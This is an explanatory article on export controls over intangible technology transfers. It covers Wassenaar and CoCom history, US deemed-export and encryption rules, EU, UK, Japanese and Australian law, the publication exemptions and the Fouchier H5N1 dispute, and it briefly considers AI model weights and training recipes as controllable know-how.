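# Export controls on know-how: how they work, how often violations are caught, and what this means for AI

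## What is an intangible technology transfer?

An intangible technology transfer is the passing of controlled technical information without shipping an object. An engineer who emails the drawings of a missile part to a customer abroad makes such a transfer. So does a specialist who travels there to teach the customer's staff how to machine the part. Many states treat both acts as exports, much like shipping the part itself, and may require permission beforehand.

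That permission is an export licence. It usually covers a particular item going to a particular recipient, and officials grant or refuse it after considering what the item can do, who wants it and how they intend to use it. Most trade needs no licence. Exporters can check whether theirs does by consulting a control list, which sets out the goods, software and technology whose export may need one. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) is typical. It combines a military list, a dual-use list and several smaller ones, including one for radioactive sources. Its main dual-use part has ten categories, ranging from nuclear materials to aerospace.

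"Dual-use" items have both civilian and military applications. *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of carbon fibre. The technology for making high-quality carbon-fibre components can be used to make sports equipment, but also missiles and the machinery that produces weapons-grade nuclear material.

Control lists handle this double character largely through numerical thresholds. Many national lists copy theirs from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding group of 42 states that agrees common control lists for arms and dual-use items. One entry in its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers structures that combine a carbon or metal base with carbon fibres above a stated stiffness and strength for their weight. The entry exempts semi-finished items meant purely for sporting goods.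 Member states update the entries as industry changes. In 2025 they revised the entries on lasers and imaging sensors and dropped certain temperature sensors, which they now judge to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The European Commission brought the EU's list into line in September 2026, adding chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

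### Why states control information as well as goods

Banning the export of a jet engine achieves little if the plans for it can still be sent abroad. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) made this argument early and bluntly. The board advises the US Department of Defense. Its task force, led by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, set up four subcommittees to study airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how raises a country's strategic capability far more than access to applied research does. The task force added that selling a finished product does not usually transfer current know-how of this kind.

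The argument depended on two features of know-how. First, it accumulates, because a country that has learned to make one generation of engines can build on that knowledge to develop the next. Second, it cannot be taken back. A supplier can stop delivering engines or spare parts, but the release of know-how "is an irreversible decision", in the Defense Science Board's phrase. The Board's task force also held that know-how transfers most effectively when the supplier actively helps the recipient learn it. It ranked the export of a full set of design and manufacturing information, together with people to teach it, as the most effective form of transfer.

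Many of the task force's members came from companies that sold high-technology goods, so its recommendation to free most products without direct military significance from control was convenient for them. That is a reason to be careful with its view that products matter little, but its point about irreversibility holds regardless of who makes it.

Another, simpler reason concerns using a weapon rather than building one. Bromley and Maletta (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that many complex weapons work less well for a buyer who lacks the accompanying software and technical data.

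### Technology as a legal term

In export control law, "technology" means information, not devices as in everyday speech. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines it as specific information necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of a product, and defines each of those terms too. Development covers every stage before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. Production runs from product engineering through assembly to quality assurance. Use means operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing.

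A further term, "required", limits the controls to the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance on the list. Without that limit, they would cover nearly everything an engineering firm knows. In the carbon-fibre entry, the heating schedule that gives a fibre its listed stiffness would count, but general advice on running a clean workshop would not. Information that counts is controlled whatever it is used for, so exporting the schedule still requires a licence even if the foreign factory intends to make only tennis rackets. The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research, the minimum needed for a patent application, and, with a few exceptions, the minimum a customer needs to install, run and repair something lawfully bought.

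Technology in this sense takes two forms. Technical data is recorded information, such as blueprints, diagrams, formulae, specifications and manuals. Technical assistance is what people provide in person, such as instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting. A visiting engineer who hands out drawings during a training course provides both, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition allows for this overlap. National wording varies a little. For example, the UK government includes algorithms and source code in its examples of recorded information, but the Wassenaar definition does not.

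### The thing and the means

The word "intangible" can describe what passes or how it passes, and a good deal of confusion comes from running the two together. Bromley and Maletta keep them apart with three cases:

| Case | What passes | How it passes | Intangible transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a disc of controlled software abroad | Tangible | Tangible | No |
| Emailing a file of controlled technical data abroad | Tangible | Intangible | Yes |
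| Teaching a workshop abroad on controlled know-how | Intangible | Intangible | Yes |

SIPRI calls an emailed file tangible because a file is always stored on something, such as a disc, a laptop or a server, while the knowledge a teacher brings to a workshop is in the teacher's head. Scott and colleagues instead class both emails and conversations as intangible technology. Both usages count the email and the workshop as intangible transfers, but SIPRI's preserves a practical difference. An emailed file leaves copies with the sender and probably the recipient, while a conversation may leave nothing behind.

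The teacher often brings tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that is hard to write down and usually spreads through working with people who have it. A beginner who follows a recipe to the letter can still bake a flat cake, because nobody wrote down how stiff the batter should feel or how much hotter the oven runs at the back. An afternoon beside a practised baker helps more than a longer recipe would. Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, was thinking of scientists, who know more than they can tell. A US official discussing Chinese weapon designs that had reached Pakistan also used the baking comparison, remarking that owning the cookbook does not get you a cake at the first attempt. Bromley and Maletta, who repeat the remark, conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a determined weapons programme but does not stop it.

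They also treat technical assistance and tacit knowledge as roughly the same thing, which oversimplifies. A consultant who tells a client the right furnace temperature is giving technical assistance, but the temperature isn't tacit knowledge, because it could have been sent in an email. People carry both kinds of knowledge across borders, including skills that take months of practice to pass on and facts that can be shared in a sentence.

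### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Controls on information began as part of the Western embargo against the communist states. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Others soon joined, including West Germany and Japan. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty and no power of enforcement. CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the East needed the others to approve an exception unanimously. Refusals were rare. In 1977 the committee turned down 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered, and the United States had objected to 30 of those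 31.

Technology was among CoCom's most contentious subjects. European governments and companies complained of the cost and doubted that the controls held back the Soviet economy. Bromley and Maletta, relying partly on an unpublished briefing note by Joachim Wahren, trace how the rules developed. In the 1970s the members adopted a General Technology Note, which extended control to technical data and technical assistance for everything on the lists, "insofar as national legislation allowed". With that proviso, the members acknowledged that some governments had no legal means of policing what their engineers said. In the early 1990s they narrowed the rule to technology "required" for a listed item and gave each category of the list its own technology section. Exporters still work with this structure.

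After the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins. They kept applying its lists at home in the meantime. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was agreed on 19 December 1995 in the Dutch town of Wassenaar, and its new lists took effect on 1 November 1996. Its 33 founding members included Russia. The new group adopted CoCom's approach to technology, as did three other groups of supplier states, which deal with nuclear items, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

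Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, export decisions are left to national discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, this means that each country decides for itself what to export and no other member can block its decision. Members of the arrangement's predecessor, CoCom, could veto each other's exports. Wassenaar members share a control list and a vocabulary, but each licenses and polices its own exporters.

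While the governments were settling this, the ways of moving information changed. According to Bromley and Maletta, most companies in 2000 still found it hard to communicate electronically across borders, even with their own foreign offices. By 2003, licensing authorities were seeing a marked rise in the controlled software and data that firms sent electronically. The Wassenaar members had agreed in 2001 that national law should allow control of listed software and technology however the transfer takes place, but putting this into practice was harder than agreeing on it.

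Customs control depends on things that stop at a border, so it can miss software sent by email. F. Amanda DeBusk, then in charge of export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, gave an example in a speech (DeBusk 2000, *Export Enforcement and the Challenge of Intangible Technology Transfers*). A company had emailed controlled software to a foreign customer without a licence, which left no box to inspect, no shipping papers at a freight forwarder, and no export declaration to analyse. She also observed that the results of millions of dollars of research could fit on a floppy disk and leave the country in a shirt pocket.

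Cloud computing has since made it unclear when an export happens. A provider may move a company's files between servers in several countries according to demand and cost, and it is not obvious whether the company or the provider has made the export. Cheap travel has also made technical assistance harder to control, because more engineers and students cross borders with working knowledge that customs officers cannot inspect. This is why Bromley and Maletta think export controls on know-how need support from other measures, particularly visa screening.

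### Model weights and training recipes

Artificial intelligence has added model weights and training recipes to the things that states may want to keep from spreading. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Adjusting them until the model performs well is long and expensive, but afterwards anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers without the staff or data that produced it. A training recipe is the set of methods, settings, data choices and engineering practices behind a model. It includes which text to discard, what order to present the rest in, how fast to adjust the weights, and what to do when a run across thousands of chips starts to go wrong.

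A model's weights take up far more storage than a written account of how to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. DeBusk's floppy disk held about 1.4 megabytes, so the file would fill about 700,000 such disks. One disk could hold about 700 pages of plain text, enough for a very detailed account of how to train the model.

Model weights have to be transferred as a file, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers or explain them in conversation. The file's size is not much of an obstacle to a thief, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. But a laboratory that wants to protect its weights has a specific file to guard and can watch for large amounts of data leaving its network. In the SIPRI table's terms, weights can be transferred by disc or email but not through a workshop.

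A recipe can be transferred by all three routes. Some of it is tacit, like the baker's feel for batter, and moves only with people who have done the work. Much of the rest fits in a short document or in one person's memory, so an engineer who changes employers takes it along without copying anything.

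## Which transfers need a licence?

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not legally binding, so whether a transfer needs a licence depends on how each country has written the shared control list into its own law. An engineer who emails missile drawings abroad without a required licence breaks the law of the country she works in. Governments that use the same list still disagree about some basic matters, including whether a conversation between two people in the same office can be an export.

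### The common rule and its gaps

The General Technology Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's list controls technology "required" for a listed item, but only "according to the provisions in each Category". Each category has its own technology entries, which may be narrower than the note. The main entry for electronics covers development and production but not use.

An exporter therefore starts by checking whether the hardware is on the control list. If a chip-making machine is listed, she asks whether her information is peculiarly responsible for the machine's listed performance, and then whether it helps someone design or build the machine or only run it. Under the electronics entry, the design drawings would normally need a licence and the operator's handbook would not.

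The note does not define what counts as a transfer or when one takes place. The members tried to fill that gap with two pages of advice, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006). It recommends that governments define in law which acts count as intangible exports and when they occur, for both speech and electronic messages. It also recommends that officials seek out the companies, universities and individuals who hold controlled technology and help them set up compliance programmes.

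The rest of the advice concerns enforcement. Exporters should keep records of what they transferred, to whom and between which dates. Governments should check those records, train investigators, monitor suspected violators and punish those who break the rules. The record-keeping advice covers only transfers "for which licenses have been issued". Inspectors can use these records to check whether a firm kept to the terms of its licence, but the records are much less useful for finding transfers for which nobody sought a licence.

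The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which supplier states coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, took up the same problem almost two decades later. At their July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, its members endorsed a *Good Practices* paper on intangible transfers, which offers practical measures for limiting the unlicensed transfer of sensitive nuclear technology. This paper too is advice, and its date suggests that governments still found the subject difficult long after they had agreed on the principle.

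States interpret the same list entries differently and require different amounts of evidence before they refuse a licence, according to *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), a SIPRI guide to controls on commercial hacking tools. States may also control more than the common lists contain. At least 22 countries outside both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU use one of the two dual-use lists.

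The control lists have begun to differ. Additions to the Wassenaar list require consensus, and Russia has vetoed several, so the EU and a growing number of states have adopted the proposed controls on their own, according to SIPRI. The EU did so through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that this was the first time the EU list had included emerging technologies that the international groups had not agreed on. These entries are numbered in a separate "500" series and have been under control since 15 November 2025. Exporters can no longer assume that an item missing from the Wassenaar list can leave the EU without a licence.

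### The American rules for dual-use technology

The United States has two main sets of export regulations. Dual-use items come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department runs through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Arms come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. An engineer has to know first which set applies, because the licence requirement can differ between them, even for the same person and the same conversation.

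Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything in the United States, and nearly everything of US origin anywhere in the world, is "subject to the EAR". Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, the American dual-use list, are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence. Some information is not subject to the EAR at all, notably published information, the results of fundamental research and the content of ordinary university courses.

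If the technology is on the list, the next question is whether anyone is exporting it. An export is a "shipment or transmission out of the United States" in any manner, including by email, by phone or on a laptop in a suitcase. Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the country is also an export. BIS defines "release" as an oral or written exchange of the technology, or an inspection that reveals it. A foreign visitor who walks past a closed machine learns nothing controlled, but the host may release technology by opening the machine if the visitor can then see how it achieves its performance.

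Whether a listed item needs a licence also depends on its destination. Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile proliferation, and a country chart shows which destinations need a licence for each reason. The same drawings may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Where the chart requires a licence, the exporter may still be able to use a licence exception. Separate rules on end use can require a licence even for unlisted items, for example if the exporter knows that they are meant for a missile programme.

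US controls still apply to technology after it leaves the country. A Dutch company that receives controlled US drawings and forwards them to India makes a "reexport", which may need its own permission from BIS. If the company mixes the drawings into its own designs, the result generally stays outside the EAR as long as the controlled US part is no more than 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran. The company must file a report before it relies on this allowance. The allowance does not cover certain jet-engine technology, and US rules can apply even when foreign engineers only consult the American material in their own work.

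### Deemed exports

A release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. The rule treats it as an export to the person's home country, so an employer needs a licence for the release if it would need one to send the same technology there.

"Home country" here means the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of an Indian national in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. If he has permanent residence in Britain and then comes to the United States, BIS treats releases to him as exports to Britain. It does the same if he becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, because his most recent citizenship counts.

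The Bureau of Industry and Security does not apply the rule to US citizens, green card holders (permanent residents) or protected persons such as refugees, even if they were born abroad. The rule does apply to foreign tourists, students, sailors, airline staff and diplomats. Most of them will never encounter controlled technology, but a graduate student in an engineering laboratory might well.

For software, the rule covers source code, which people write and can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in California use a controlled program without making a deemed export, but it may need a licence to show her the source code.

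The nationality test is easy to administer because an employer usually needs only one or two documents, but it is a poor measure of risk. An employer can tell little from a person's latest passport about whom she will talk to after work, and an engineer who was born in China and became Canadian last year counts as Canadian.

BIS itself applies a more thorough test to some releases outside the United States. When a French company shows US technology to an Indian employee in Paris, the release is a "deemed reexport" to India. But if the company already has authority to hold the technology, it may be able to share it with regular employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo. These contacts include regular travel to such a country and having business relationships, a home or a salary there. The company must also have the employee sign a non-disclosure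 agreement, keep records of the screening and maintain procedures against diversion. Under the regulations, nationality alone does not prohibit access in such a case, whereas the basic rule for an office in California depends on nationality or residence.

### Arms technology and past passports

The ITAR call the information they control "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, defines this mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article. The definition also covers software directly related to such articles and classified information about them. It excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain and basic marketing descriptions. For example, the design of a seeker that lets a missile hit a moving ship is technical data,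 but an advertisement saying that the missile can do this is not.

The ITAR also have a deemed-export rule, but it defines nationality much more broadly. *§ 120.50 Export* in the Code of Federal Regulations treats a release of technical data to a foreign person in the United States as an export to every country "in which the foreign person has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". The engineer who moved from China to Canada counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR, even if she has given up her Chinese citizenship. Since American policy is to refuse arms exports to China, the ITAR rule can keep her out of a project altogether.

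The State Department proposed in 2022 to stop counting past citizenships. The law firm WSGR welcomed the proposal, partly because foreign companies that ask employees about former nationalities risk breaking anti-discrimination or human rights law in their own countries. The two sets of rules would still have differed, because the State Department would have counted both citizenships of a person who currently holds two. The regulation as revised in January 2025 kept the old wording, and Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, still gives the "held or holds" test.

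The ITAR cover help as well as information. Performing a "defense service" for a foreign person is itself an export, whether it happens in the United States or abroad. The rules therefore apply to an engineer who helps a foreign air force repair a fighter, even if the engineer hands over no documents.

### When encrypted data is not an export

A rule against sending technology abroad would, if read strictly, make ordinary computing very difficult, because even a file sent from Boston to Denver may pass through a server in another country. In 2016 BIS dealt with this by declaring that certain encrypted transfers are not exports.

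The conditions for unclassified data are strict. The sender must encrypt it end to end, so that it stays unreadable between the sender's secure network and the recipient's, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be at least as effective. Nobody may intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, though data passing through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so an engineer can keep her own encrypted files on a foreign server.

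Many ordinary cloud services would fail the test. If the provider encrypts the files on its own servers and holds the keys, a third party can decrypt them, so the customer cannot use the exemption.

The ITAR contain a similar exemption with tighter limits in *§ 120.54* (eCFR), which lists activities that are not exports. The sender may not intentionally send the data to a person in a proscribed country, such as China, or send it from one. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone with separate authority to receive the data.

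Under these exemptions, who can unlock the data matters more than whether it crosses a border. Under the EAR, a person who hands over a password, knowing that it will release technology without a required licence, needs the same permission as for sending the technology itself. For the ITAR, the State Department said in the Federal Register (2016), the government's official journal, that being able to open a file does not count as a release until the person actually opens it. A foreign IT administrator with rights to a folder of missile drawings has therefore received nothing until she opens one. A company that keeps no access logs would have trouble showing whether she did.

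### Europe: the email and the workshop

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets out the EU's rules. It applies directly in every member state, although national authorities issue the licences and set the penalties. Exporters need authorisation to send any item on the EU list out of the Union. For friendly destinations and some low-risk transactions, this may be a general authorisation, which any exporter who meets its conditions can use without waiting for a decision on their own case.

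In the text published by the Council of the European Union, "export" includes sending technology abroad by email, fax or any other electronic means. It also includes describing controlled technology over the telephone and making a file available online to someone outside the Union. The exporter is whoever decides to send the technology, whether an individual researcher or a company.

Teaching in person falls under a separate heading, "technical assistance". This covers assistance given from the EU to someone abroad, by an EU resident while abroad, or to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the Union. But the duty to get a licence is much narrower than it is for exports. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*, it applies when the assistance concerns a listed item intended for one of three uses: weapons of mass destruction, certain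 military purposes in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for military goods already exported illegally. The requirement takes effect when the authority warns the provider that the item may be meant for such a use, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

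Because export and assistance fall under separate rules, the need for a licence can depend, oddly, on how the same material is shared. A Dutch specialist who emails slides on listed technology to a customer in India needs a licence, whatever the customer plans to do with them. If she flies to India and explains the material from memory, she needs one only if one of the dangerous uses is involved. If she takes the slides on her laptop, the export rule applies again, because carrying a listed item out in personal baggage also counts as an export.

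Under the regulation, an arms embargo counts only if it rests on certain formal acts, such as a Council decision or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration by EU leaders, which does not plainly fit that definition. An assistance provider may therefore find it harder to work out whether the rule applies to a Chinese army laboratory than to a Russian one.

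The rules on cloud storage are also less settled in the EU than in the United States. The EU regulation has no exemption for encrypted files. Its preamble says only that general licences or "harmonised interpretations" should be available for some transmissions, such as those to a cloud. A group of EU and national officials is working on guidelines for intangible transfers, according to Bromley and Brockmann.

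### Britain, Japan and Australia

Britain left the EU before the 2021 regulation and still uses an amended version of the earlier one, as the UK government's account of the list's legal basis shows. Northern Ireland applies the newer EU rules. Both follow the same basic rule that sending listed technology abroad needs a licence, whether on paper, on a device or over a network.

Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls*, a law firm's summary, explains that a caller needs a licence if she reads out the controlled part of a document, or describes it well enough to achieve substantially the same result. She can mention that a drawing exists without a licence, but may need one to talk a colleague through its dimensions. A video presentation that shows controlled technology to viewers abroad also needs a licence.

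British exporters must also keep records of their intangible transfers. In the Institute of Export & International Trade's *Export control compliance experts answer your questions on intangible technology transfers*, a former government inspector says that inspectors ask to see these records. The UK controls some transfers within the country, but only where the technology is connected with weapons of mass destruction. Britain has been clearer than the EU about China, which it added in 2022 to the countries covered by its military end-use control.

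Japan's rules are based on residence. A resident needs a licence to pass listed technology to a non-resident, even if both are in Japan. For many years, foreigners counted as residents once they took a job in Japan or had lived there for six months, so their colleagues could share listed technology with them without a licence. Since 1 May 2022, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has treated residents as non-residents if they work under the direction of a foreign government or company, get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

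A Japanese professor with a large stipend from Beijing may therefore come under the Japanese rule, while a Chinese engineer who has settled in Osaka and has no such ties does not. Such ties seem a better guide than nationality to where knowledge may go, but they are harder to check. An employer can ask to see a passport but has to rely largely on what an employee discloses about foreign income.

Japan and Australia now have rules that partly resemble the US deemed-export system, which the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel advising the US Commerce Department, described in 2007 as the only one. Japan's rule is based on residence, while Australia's rules have been much closer to the American model since amendments took effect in 2024. A person who supplies listed technology to a foreigner inside Australia may now need a permit, although citizens and permanent residents of some 25 friendly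 countries are exempt.

The National Law Review also calls the EU's control on assistance to visitors a type of deemed-export control. The label fits only loosely, because the EU rule depends on residence and applies only where a suspect use is involved, while the United States can require a licence for a civilian project with no sign of misuse. The United States is still unusual in how extensively it controls domestic transfers based on nationality, but it is no longer the only country with such controls.

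### One engineer's notes, four routes to China

Suppose an engineer has written notes on a process for making advanced chips. The notes contain listed technology, both the United States and the EU require a licence to send it to China, and no exemption applies. In the American version of this example she works in California, and in the European version she works in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands.

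| What happens | US law (EAR) | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| She emails the notes to Shanghai | Licence before sending | Licence before sending |
| She shows them to a Chinese colleague in her office | Usually a licence before showing them | No licence if the colleague lives in the EU; for a visitor, only if a dangerous use triggers the assistance rule |
| She stores them, encrypted, on a foreign server | No licence if she meets the encryption conditions | No general exemption; depends on the national authority |
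| A Chinese employee remembers them and moves home | Usually a licence when the employee first learns them; perhaps another when she shares them | Usually none once she has left the EU |

The email is the simple case. In both places the engineer needs a licence before she sends it, even if her correspondent is an American or Dutch citizen, because the notes are going to China. Encrypting the message does not change this, because her correspondent in Shanghai would be able to read it and would store it there. If the engineer in Eindhoven got the notes from a Californian parent company, she may need an American licence as well as a Dutch one.

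The two systems differ when the engineer shows the notes to a colleague. In California, the employer must check the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence and get a licence before the conversation. It needs no licence if the colleague has a green card, or if he has since become, for example, a Canadian citizen and the process can be exported to Canada without one. BIS has also excluded some advanced chip technology from the deemed-export rule, so the employer would need no licence if the notes fell within that exclusion. In Eindhoven, a Chinese colleague who lives in the Netherlands is not a visitor from a third country, so the assistance rule does not apply and the engineer can explain the whole process to him in person. If he goes to Shanghai on holiday and asks her to email him a page of the notes, she needs a licence to send it.

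Under American rules, if the engineer encrypts the notes herself, keeps the only key and uses a server in Singapore, she has not exported them. If the server is in China, or the cloud company has the key, she loses the exemption and has to treat the upload as an export to the country where the server is. Giving the key to a colleague in Shanghai would require a licence even if the file stayed in Singapore. Her Dutch counterpart has no such exemption and would be wise to ask her export control authority before uploading anything.

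The employee who carries the notes in her memory is the hardest to fit into either system. In California, she could not lawfully learn the process without a deemed-export licence, to which BIS can attach conditions. The law treats the export to China as having happened when she learned the process, before she boards the plane. Once in China, she may need further permission to explain the process to a new employer, since the EAR cover oral exchanges abroad and can treat a change of user within a country as a separate transfer. Until 2016, the regulations listed the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a form of release.

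If she had a green card when she read the notes, however, her employer needed no licence to teach her. The first release to need one may be a conversation in Shanghai. She would have to ask BIS for permission to hold it, and no official would have had an earlier chance to consider the risk.

She can usually leave Eindhoven without a licence and work without one afterwards. The knowledge in her memory doesn't count as an electronic transmission or as an item in her baggage. The EU's rule on assistance abroad applies to people who live or are established in a member state, and she no longer does after the move. If she stayed a Dutch resident and flew to Shanghai for a week of consulting, the rule could apply, but only if the work was connected with one of the dangerous uses. Her employer may still have a claim against her under a confidentiality agreement, but that falls under contract and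 trade-secret law.

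## Can export law stop a publication?

Export law mostly controls information that its holders keep private, and lawful publication usually ends the control for everyone. This follows from two exemptions, one for information that is already public and one for research that its authors intend to publish. The engineer in California needs a licence to email her notes to Shanghai. If her employer let her post them on an open website, the American dual-use rules would not normally require a licence, even though anyone in Shanghai could then download them.

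### Published information

The current EAR wording, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through a public library, an open conference or a public website qualifies. So does publication in a journal that charges for access, as long as anyone can buy a subscription. The definition also covers manuscripts sent to co-authors, editors and reviewers, at home or abroad, if the author intends the work to become public on acceptance. A physicist in Boston can therefore email such a draft to a reviewer in Beijing without a licence.

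The author does not have to ask BIS before publishing. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016) kept the provision on internet posting, although one commenter called it a "loophole" because a website can be obscure and a post can vanish within hours. Another commenter observed that the definition does not cover information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws. Its older guidance, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), is similar. If a scientist publishes without the clearance that her Energy Department grant requires, her paper is outside the EAR, but she may face penalties under other laws. A leak may therefore end export control over the information even if the leaker is imprisoned for it.

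The arms rules are stricter. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a proposed rule, would have stated explicitly that nobody may release technical data to the public without government approval. The department said this requirement was "not new". Thirty people objected to the provision in comments to BIS, which replied that it could not change another department's rules. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the current ITAR list of ways information can enter the public domain. The list includes general public release only "after approval" by the responsible agency. In the State Department's view, missile data posted without approval is still controlled, no matter how many people have read it.

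### Fundamental research

The second exemption dates from a Cold War dispute over Soviet access to American laboratories. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open science. The Reagan administration used this finding as the basis for National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which it adopted in September 1985 as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (The White House, 1985).

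The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly among scientists, as opposed to proprietary work and industrial development. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Agencies must also periodically review existing grants for possible classification.

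The directive allows other restrictions where "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary from the time, called this a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. That was a fair reading of the text, because export control law is statutory. In practice, how much the exemption protects depends on how the export regulations define it.

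The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and share widely, provided the team has accepted no restrictions meant to protect trade secrets or national security. Technology that arises from such research and is intended for publication is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The research can qualify whoever funds it, even if it takes place in a company laboratory. According to BIS guidance, a journal does not have to accept the work. A foreign doctoral student can therefore join the project and see its unpublished results without a deemed-export licence.

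The Wassenaar and EU lists have a narrower exemption than US rules. It covers "basic scientific research", which means work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not at a practical goal. A project to build a better turbine blade could count as fundamental research under US rules if the team is free to publish everything, but it probably wouldn't count as basic scientific research under the EU list.

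### How researchers lose the exemption

A research team can lose the American exemption by signing a contract that lets a sponsor block publication, because the results are then no longer intended for publication in the legal sense. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that accepting limits on the citizenship of team members has the same effect. Oklahoma State University says that specific access and dissemination controls on government-funded research also have this effect under the ITAR. Such restrictions were part of the case against John Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor convicted in 2008 over work for the US Air Force.

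According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a sponsor's review does not count as a restriction if it only delays a paper briefly to protect patent rights, or checks that the paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. A general reminder that the government could classify the work does not count either. If the parties later lift a restriction, the results qualify again.

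The exemption covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. If a chip company lends a university its confidential process manual, the manual remains controlled, while the students' own findings may be exempt. If the researchers later decide to keep a result proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR, though it needs a licence only if the control list requires one for the destination.

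### The bird flu paper

The best-known European test of these exemptions involved H5N1 bird flu. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus transmissible through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but hardly ever spread from person to person. Fouchier's team had needed only about five mutations to make it spread through the air between ferrets.

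The team submitted a paper to the journal *Science*. An American advisory board on biosecurity first recommended removing the methods, then in March 2012 approved a revised version in full. The Dutch government still wanted a say in its publication. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, an article and interview on a disarmament website, many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper outright but had no law that let them. They did have the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers technology for making certain pathogens and applied because sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States was an export.

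At a meeting in London that April, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had done similar work in Wisconsin, described his methods in detail. Fouchier had to avoid discussing his because the Netherlands required an export licence that he did not have. In CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he said his team would "never apply for an export permit" for a scientific manuscript. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison. He applied under protest and received the licence before the end of the month. The paper came out in June 2012, and anyone could then read the methods without a licence.

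Erasmus went to court anyway, to avoid having to ask again. According to Scott and colleagues' account of the judgments, Fouchier said that the work sought general knowledge of how flu spreads through the air, not a product, and that his methods were already public because he had only applied known techniques to a new virus. He also argued that researchers should decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, and that the state should step in only if they get it wrong.

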